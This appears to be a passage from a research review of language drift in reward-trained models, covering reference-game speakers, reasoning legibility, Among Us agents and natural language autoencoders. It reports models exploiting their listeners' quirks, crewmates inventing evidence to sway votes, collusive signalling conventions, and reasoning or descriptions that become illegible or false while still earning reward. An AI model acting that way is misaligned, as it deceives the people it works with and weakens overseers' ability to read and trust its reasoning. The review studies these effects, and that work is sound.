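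The researchers used two frozen listeners. One was the original Molmo, asked to point at the object. The other was a version trained to predict where a person looks while hearing each word of a description. For most of the rewards, they tracked where the listener pointed, word by word. They tested the resulting speakers on Qwen2.5-VL, another vision-language model, and on people, who heard the descriptions from a speech synthesizer and clicked on the photograph. Qwen's scores are lower throughout because it had to draw a box that closely matched the target's.

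| What training rewarded | Listener in training | Words | Qwen's success | Human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | | 15.4 | 45.7% | 75.2% |
| Right answer after the whole description | Molmo | 18.1 | 61.9% | 86.0% |
| Reaching the target at any point | Molmo | 24.4 | 58.0% | 85.0% |
| Reaching the target at any point | Gaze model | 9.5 | 51.8% | 80.0% |
| Last look on the target | Gaze model | 11.0 | 54.3% | 77.7% |
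| Words that bring the listener closer | Gaze model | 4.0 | 51.4% | 75.5% |
| Words that bring the listener closer | Molmo | 4.4 | 52.1% | 73.9% |
| Words up to the first hit | Gaze model | 4.2 | 54.2% | 73.3% |
| Words up to the first hit | Molmo | 2.0 | 46.2% | 66.8% |
| Human descriptions | | 3.4 | 89.0% | 92.5% |

Across the nine machine speakers, Qwen's success correlates at 0.81 with human success, so an independent frozen listener is a fair guide to how well people understand. But three of the eight trained speakers did better than the original Molmo when Qwen was the listener and worse when people were. Two of them scored less than 2 points below the original Molmo with people, which could be chance. The third, which used only two words on average, scored 8 points below.

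That speaker described a man in a pink shirt as "Man". On pictures with several similar objects, human listeners' success rate was 11 points lower with its descriptions than with the original model's. On pictures with one prominent object, the rates were equal. This pattern fits descriptions that are true but leave out too much. It is weak evidence that the words kept their meanings, though, because people can click on the only prominent object whatever the words are.

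Some speakers also learned habits that suited only the machine listener. The speaker rewarded for bringing Molmo closer to the target put double spaces in 53% of its descriptions, sometimes in the middle of a word, which caused problems for the speech synthesizer. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens gave Molmo more chances to find the target. The two-word speaker occasionally sent bare coordinates, which Molmo can interpret because its training included them.

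The KL penalty did not prevent these habits. At β = 0.02, it takes 50 nats of divergence to offset one point of reward, so a habit that reliably earns reward from the listener can survive the penalty. The penalty did prevent a worse problem, since one speaker trained without it earned more reward and shrank its descriptions to one or two tokens.

A small number of human examples worked almost as well as reward training and produced much shorter descriptions. Fine-tuning Molmo on about 88 human descriptions, 1% of a set of 8,800, gave Qwen a success rate of 60.3% with just over three words per description. The best reward-trained speaker reached 61.9% with nearly 20 words. When the researchers added gaze rewards after this fine-tuning, Qwen's success rate fell. They did not test these versions on people.

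*Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) also found, in a user study, that gains with model listeners carried over to people. Speakers trained to be understood by model listeners explained how to classify birds by features such as colour and pattern, and their explanations made human participants more accurate. The study used only five species, which the researchers chose partly because the model listeners did well on them.

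### Joint, frozen and human listeners

Gains with frozen listeners have carried over to people better than gains with joint listeners. Ou and colleagues' method gained 23 points with ALBEF and 17 with people, and Wright and Suhr's best speaker gained 16 with Qwen and 11 with people. In the 2020 experiments, one reranker gained 14 points with its joint listener and none with people, although another did help people.

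Freezing is only one of many differences between these studies. The later ones also used larger models trained on far more human text. The 2020 experiments did compare joint and fixed listeners directly, but found that the fixed one benefited people only slightly. The main argument for freezing is still that the listener cannot adapt, which *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) mentions as an added benefit of its own frozen listener. But a frozen listener can still have quirks, as the double spaces show.

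Human listeners remove that problem because a signal they do not understand earns no reward. *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (2024) trained a vision-language speaker on its successes and failures in communicating with people, using scenes that the speaker and listener see from different positions. Pairs of people succeeded at this task 87.6% of the time, far more often than any model the researchers evaluated. This training is expensive because every example needs a person's answer. Wright and Suhr's gaze model, a frozen listener trained to behave more like a person, is a cheaper substitute.

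### Three reasons why people may fail

When people understand a speaker less well than a machine listener does, the speaker may have given a word a new meaning, which can send people to the wrong picture, or used a cue they do not notice, which leaves them guessing. The speaker may also have made an error, such as mistaking one particular dog for a cat. An error misleads both people and a machine listener that understands ordinary English, unless other words in the message identify the target.

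A caption with an error can still lead a person to the right image. One tuned caption in Dessì and colleagues' 2023 study wrongly called a cartoon figure a bird, but it also mentioned a pink nose, which was enough for the participant to find the image.

Similar distractors are good for revealing private cues but can hide a reassigned noun. Most of the researchers used very similar images to make the task hard. If all ten frames show the same dog and the speaker calls it "cat", people can only guess which frame it means, just as they would if they missed a private cue.

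| Study | Reassigned words | Cues people do not notice | Plain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreas and Klein | Not tested, and unlikely with a listener that never adapts | Little room for visual ones, since the listener receives a list of objects and actions instead of a picture | Only in examples |
| Ou and colleagues | No | Partly, from the gap between ALBEF and people | No, though fluency ratings reveal garbled captions |
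| Dessì and colleagues, 2022 | No, because the frames are too similar | Yes, though not what the cues are | Only in examples |
| Dessì and colleagues, 2023 | No | No, because they report no retriever score for the images shown to people | Only in examples |
| Wright and Suhr | Not separately from errors | Partly, from counts of double spaces and coordinates | Yes, in a small sample |

Wright and Suhr came closest to separating the three. One of them labelled a sample of descriptions as well specified, ambiguous or incorrect, and found that the gaze-trained speaker with the shortest descriptions was ambiguous more often. But a reassigned word would also count as incorrect in this scheme. To tell a reassigned word from an ordinary mistake, researchers would have to follow one word across many pictures, which none of these studies did. A reassigned word is wrong in the same way each time, and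 the listener trained with the speaker still finds the target.

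## Changed word use in large language models trained with reward

Large language models now often write out their reasoning before answering a question, and many developers train them with rewards that depend only on whether the final answer is correct. The reasoning resembles a message in a reference game, except that the same network writes and reads it. As speaker, the model produces reasoning z for a question x with probability π(z|x). As listener, it then produces an answer y with probability π(y|x,z). Training changes both probabilities at once, so the model acts as its own joint listener. Because the listener is also given the question, it may not need the reasoning to find the answer.

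### A measure of drift that includes the answer

Sullivan and Koller studied how far such training can move a model away from human language. They define drift as

LD(π) = E_x KL( P_human(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) ),

where P_human(·|x) is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for question x, and E_x averages over questions. Nobody can compute P_human, which serves only for the proofs. Since it is conditional on the question, it could in principle register a swap of "dog" and "cat" that a text-only model would miss.

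The divergence is computed in the opposite direction from the usual KL penalty, so it is large when the model almost never writes something that people do write. Either measure can be large when the other is small.

If people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, a model that always answers correctly, and reasons exactly as the successful people do, has infinite drift by this definition, because it never makes the mistakes that people make. With P_human as the reference model, its KL penalty would be only −log 0.9, or about 0.1 nats. A second model writes as people do half the time and otherwise produces one meaningless string, whose probability under P_human is e^(−100). Its drift is 0.69 nats, while its KL penalty would be about 49 nats. Most people would say that only the second model had drifted.

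### Three theorems about reward and drift

By Theorem 1, reward training permits unlimited drift. The proof mixes the starting model with one that writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write and then gives the right answer. As the starting model's share shrinks, the drift grows without limit and the reward never falls. Like the permutation argument for reference games, this shows that the reward allows drift, but not that training will produce it. Sullivan and Koller make the same distinction and cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model near its starting point.

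Supervised training on written examples can cause only a finite amount of drift (Theorem 2), because moving too far from the examples would raise the training loss above its initial value. However, the limit in the proof grows with the largest ratio, over all possible texts, between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the training data. That ratio could be extremely large for long texts, so the theorem guarantees little in practice.

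According to Theorem 3, loosening any limit on drift allows a higher reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that nobody can restrain drift without giving up some performance. But the proof depends on which answers the model gives. The model with the highest reward always gives the most likely correct answer, and its drift is infinite because people sometimes give other answers. The model that reasons like the successful 90% is one example, and none of its words has changed meaning. The theorem therefore does not show that a model has to use words in new ways to earn more reward.

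### Whether better answers imply new meanings

Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift in Theorem 3 can occur entirely in the answers, but they argue that it is still language drift. Human reasoning is mostly wrong on a task that people find hard. If a model's reasoning stays like human reasoning while its answers improve, the model must be following wrong reasoning with right answers. Its interpretation of the reasoning must then have moved away from the original meaning.

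This does not follow if the model computes its answer from the question without using the reasoning, because text that has no effect on the answer has not acquired a new interpretation. A model can also improve by writing correct reasoning more often. If one person in ten solves a problem, a model that always writes reasoning like that person's incurs a KL penalty of log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats for changing which reasoning it writes, but every word can still mean what it meant before.

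One check on the models in the experiment replaced the reasoning for each question with reasoning of similar length that the same model had written for another question. The probability of the original answer fell by roughly 0.4 for the reward-trained Gemma models, 0.6 for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen, so the text affected their answers. But the replacement text contained different numbers as well as different words, so the models may have relied on the numbers and relied little on the words around them.

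A sample from one of the Gemma models illustrates the difference. In the problem, Lily makes 50 friends, Amy makes 20 more than Lily, and the question asks for the total. The model wrote "Lily's total friends is 50 + 50 = 100", then added 20 to get the correct answer, 120. This is a valid way to group the numbers, but Lily made 50 friends, not 100. In another sample, a Llama model wrote "2 - 25 = 23" for two fewer than 25. A reward for the final answer cannot correct either statement.

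Reward-trained Llama also described a $100 grooming bill as the "cost of the dog", which Sullivan and Koller present as a change in reference. But the same reasoning ends with the correct "cost of the grooming", and a model this small makes many mistakes. To tell a new meaning from a mistake, they would have to check whether the model regularly writes "cost of" an animal when it means the cost of a service for that animal. They describe these samples as anecdotal.

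### Three small models and school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller used three base models, which had learned only to predict text: Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 billion) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion). They trained each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, using either reward training or supervised training on worked solutions. They ran each method with five random seeds per model, for 30 runs in total.

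Since the researchers could not compute drift, they measured how easily other models could follow the reasoning. They cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and showed the fragments to three small chat models without the question. The chat models had to guess the trained model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. The researchers then repeated the test with the other four runs of the same model and training method in place of the chat models.

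The legibility scores below are areas under a curve. A negative score means the readers were worse at guessing the answer from reward-trained reasoning than from supervised reasoning. The scores in brackets compare versions of the models with similar accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, reward training | Accuracy, supervised training | Legibility to chat models | Legibility to other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
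| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 (−0.28) | −0.17 (−0.15) |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 (−0.18) | −0.09 (−0.14) |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.02 (+0.01) | +0.56 (+0.39) |

Reward training made the reasoning of Llama and Gemma harder to follow, even for models given the same training from a different seed. This suggests that the habits models learned differed between runs. The scores for other runs partly reflect how good the readers are at mathematics, but the negative scores remain when accuracy is similar. Qwen's reasoning became no harder for the chat models to follow.

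Sullivan and Koller expected this difference because they hypothesise that drift accompanies the discovery of new behaviour, and Qwen had little new behaviour to learn. Before training, its first answer was already correct on 41% of the problems, but it then went on to make up and answer more questions, so the scoring program picked up the wrong answer. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after the first answer. The result fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is one model that behaved differently from two others, and Qwen also differs from them in size and pretraining data.

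Legibility can also fall without any change in meaning. In the published samples, the reward-trained Llama models often restate the facts of the problem before calculating, so a reader who gets half the text sees less of the calculation. Word meanings could also change without reducing legibility, because readers who follow only the numbers would find the reasoning legible even if the nouns were wrong. The experiment used one set of problems and did not compare runs with and without a likelihood penalty, so it provides no direct evidence on whether a penalty would have kept the reasoning legible.

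### What current training does to keep text readable

These runs used DAPO, a variant of the widely used method GRPO. The original GRPO includes a KL penalty toward a reference model. DAPO's developers removed the penalty because a model that learns to reason at length is supposed to move far from where it started. Sullivan and Koller list no penalty weight among their settings. Researchers who need people to understand the text have often kept a penalty, as Wright and Suhr did for their picture descriptions.

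Where the penalty is still used, the reference model usually receives the same prompt as the model in training, so the penalty is conditional on the prompt. Such a penalty can discourage the model from calling a dog a cat if the prompt contains the facts the words describe.

DeepSeek used a different constraint, a reward term against mixing languages. Its R1-Zero model, which learned from reward without first imitating worked examples, had produced reasoning that was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. Sullivan and Koller report that the term made the text more readable but somewhat reduced performance. They see this result as consistent with Theorem 3, though any extra term can compete with the main reward. The term affects only the form of the reasoning, so swapping two English words does not reduce this reward. Sullivan and Koller also doubt that language mixing is always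 drift, since bilingual people do it too.

Odd vocabulary is similarly hard to interpret. One of Sullivan and Koller's examples, in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Programmers already use "land" for merging code, so the word does not have a new meaning here. An excerpt from GPT-5's reasoning, revealed when the research organisation METR evaluated the model, includes the phrase "Ear illusions", and it is not clear what, if anything, "illusions" refers to. Sullivan and Koller also cite a 2025 study by Jose, in which removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably reduced their performance. This indicates that the passages were useful, but not that their words had acquired stable new referents.

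A penalty on the text a model generates also has no effect on a network that only encodes text. Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that play text adventures by choosing from a list of actions. A pretrained language model turned the game's text into vectors, and the researchers either froze it or trained it further on game rewards. After reward training on the game *Zork 1*, the vector for "bloody axe" had moved toward the one for "kitchen", because the two occur together early in the game in a situation that earns points.

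The researchers then reworded the games with paraphrases and synonyms. Agents with a frozen language model scored about as well as before, but the agent whose language model was trained with reward did worse in *Zork 1*. Reward training had also lowered scores in the original games, so the changed associations brought no advantage. The shift is in which words the network associates with each other, not in what they refer to. Still, rewording is an easy way to test for private meanings, because a listener that understands ordinary English should also understand a synonym.

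### Language models that learn to talk to each other

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025) trained language models of 1.5 billion parameters to play a version of *Among Us*, a setting closer to the earlier games between agents. Four crewmates carry out tasks in a grid of rooms while one impostor tries to kill them. When a player finds a body, the survivors discuss it in free text and vote to eject someone.

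The crewmates received a reward for winning and a KL penalty toward the original language model. The formula as printed would reward divergence, but the text makes clear that this is a mistake. Supervised training taught them to name the impostor after each message. The speaker also received, as a reward, the change in the probability that the living crewmates assigned to the true impostor. This corresponds to rewarding a speaker in a reference game for raising the listener's probability of the target.

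The penalty was necessary for fluency. When Sarkar and colleagues gave it too little weight, every reward-trained model started producing random tokens within a few rounds of training and stopped improving at the game. But when all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes sent only line breaks on their turns and then voted out whoever spoke, which was always the impostor. This strategy won nearly every game until the impostors could adapt. The same training objective, including the penalty, apparently applied here, but the penalty for silence need not be large. If the original model stayed silent on 1% of turns, always staying silent would add only 4.6 nats per turn to the penalty.

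In such a game, crewmates can tell from any message that its sender is the impostor, whatever its wording. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by freezing one crewmate, which did not learn the convention and so made it useless. They also trained the models to predict the game's next description of events. This stopped the models from putting codes for game actions into the discussion and made their messages resemble the descriptions, as in "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)". The descriptions match what happens in the game, so this training pairs words with events, as human captions pair words with pictures.

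The final crewmates won twice as often as those trained only to win. Sarkar and colleagues found that they also invented evidence to persuade the others to eject the right player. Such a lie works only if the listeners take the words in their usual sense, so it is not semantic drift. But the listeners may not have needed most of the words, because naming a player was enough to make votes against that player more likely. In one published discussion, a crewmate called Red writes "I am Player Orange", and the group ejects Orange. If the listeners took that sentence as an accusation, they gave it a meaning that no English speaker would. The sentence may equally have been a small model's mistake that had no effect on the vote.

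The researchers read samples of the messages but did not test them on people. They could have kept the name in each message, changed everything else, and seen whether the votes stayed the same. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trains models in a set of similar games with rewards for working out hidden information and for influencing others. Its software records the hidden state of each game alongside the public messages, so researchers could compare what players claim with what happened.

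### Descriptions of another network's activations

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an even closer counterpart of the reference game. The aim was to translate a language model's activations into English. An activation is a long list of numbers that the model computes at one of its layers as it processes a word. One network, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs. Another, the reconstructor, predicts the numbers from those paragraphs. The verbalizer is the speaker, the reconstructor is a joint listener, and the activation is the target.

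The reward depends only on how close the copy is to the original. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes it as

r = −2 (1 − cos(h, ĥ)),

where h is the activation, ĥ is the copy and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The reward is 0 for a perfect copy and −4 for a vector that points the opposite way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this objective does not require the text to be readable or to have any connection in meaning with the activation.

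Natural language autoencoders keep their text readable in the same two ways as the earlier studies. Claude, Anthropic's language model, summarizes the passages that produced the activations, and both networks first learn from these summaries. A KL penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to its starting point. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) attributes the fluent English to the summaries and the penalty, not to the reconstruction reward.

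Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested directly whether some of the words had kept their meaning. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the verbalizer's description of the model's activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When they added a large enough multiple of this difference, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The reconstructor therefore connected "mouse" with roughly the same representation that the model uses to write about mice. However, the edit worked only about half the time, and the researchers tested it on one poem and changed several words at once.

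*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* also used analogy tests and found a regular relationship between activations and words, but the relationship could be regular even if words had swapped meanings.

### Training that starts from false descriptions

*how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 Alignment Forum post by researchers in the MATS training programme, compares two pairs of models, each made up of a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The researchers began training one pair on descriptions that they had asked Claude to make false, and the other on ordinary descriptions. They used Anthropic's published training code for both pairs, which described the activations of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Another model then judged how many of the claims in the descriptions were true of the original passage. Reconstruction quality is scored from 0,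 for always guessing the average activation, to 1, for a perfect copy.

| Starting descriptions | Reconstruction before reward training | Reconstruction after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

After reward training, the pair that started from false descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary pair, although more than 99% of its claims were still false. The ordinary pair's reconstruction improved, but its share of true claims fell by almost two-thirds. These results come from one fairly small model. Anthropic's verbalizer for Opus 4.6 made true claims far more often, despite a lower reconstruction score of 0.61. Its claims about the general theme were true 64% of the time, and its claims about details were true 24% of the time.

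False claims in the descriptions do not prove that words had changed their referents, because the experiment does not separate two explanations. One is that most of the information came from the quotation of the passage's last word, which was usually correct even in the deliberately false descriptions. A pair trained on only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last word, reached 0.67. Under this explanation, the other paragraphs were mostly useless text, and their words had no new meanings. The other explanation is that the false claims varied with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to decode. If "a book" reliably stood for some other kind of text, that would be semantic drift in fluent English.

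In another experiment, they gave every starting description an extra sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to write it each time, but stopped within the first 12% of reward training. Because the sentence was always the same, it gave no information about the activation and took up space in a description limited to 150 tokens. Reward training thus selected against text that did not help reconstruction, but hardly selected against false text that might help.

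Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar split with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3. They tested whether the descriptions revealed useful facts, such as when a book was written or the method behind a mathematical answer. All their measures improved over the first 100 rounds of reward training. The scores for book period and mathematical method then declined, while reconstruction kept improving.

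They also tested the descriptions on a model outside the pair, the original Qwen3, which had not trained with the verbalizer. It had to identify a book's period, a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it did better with several descriptions than with the text itself. Much of the wording must therefore have stayed intelligible outside the pair. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the original Qwen3, so the two may share quirks that people do not have.

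To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward from another language model, which checked the claims in each description against the passage. Like Lee and colleagues' image reward, this reward compares the message with what it describes. Using it for the last fifty rounds of training made the claims substantially more accurate, with little harm to most other measures. Using it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, since a vague claim is less likely to be false.
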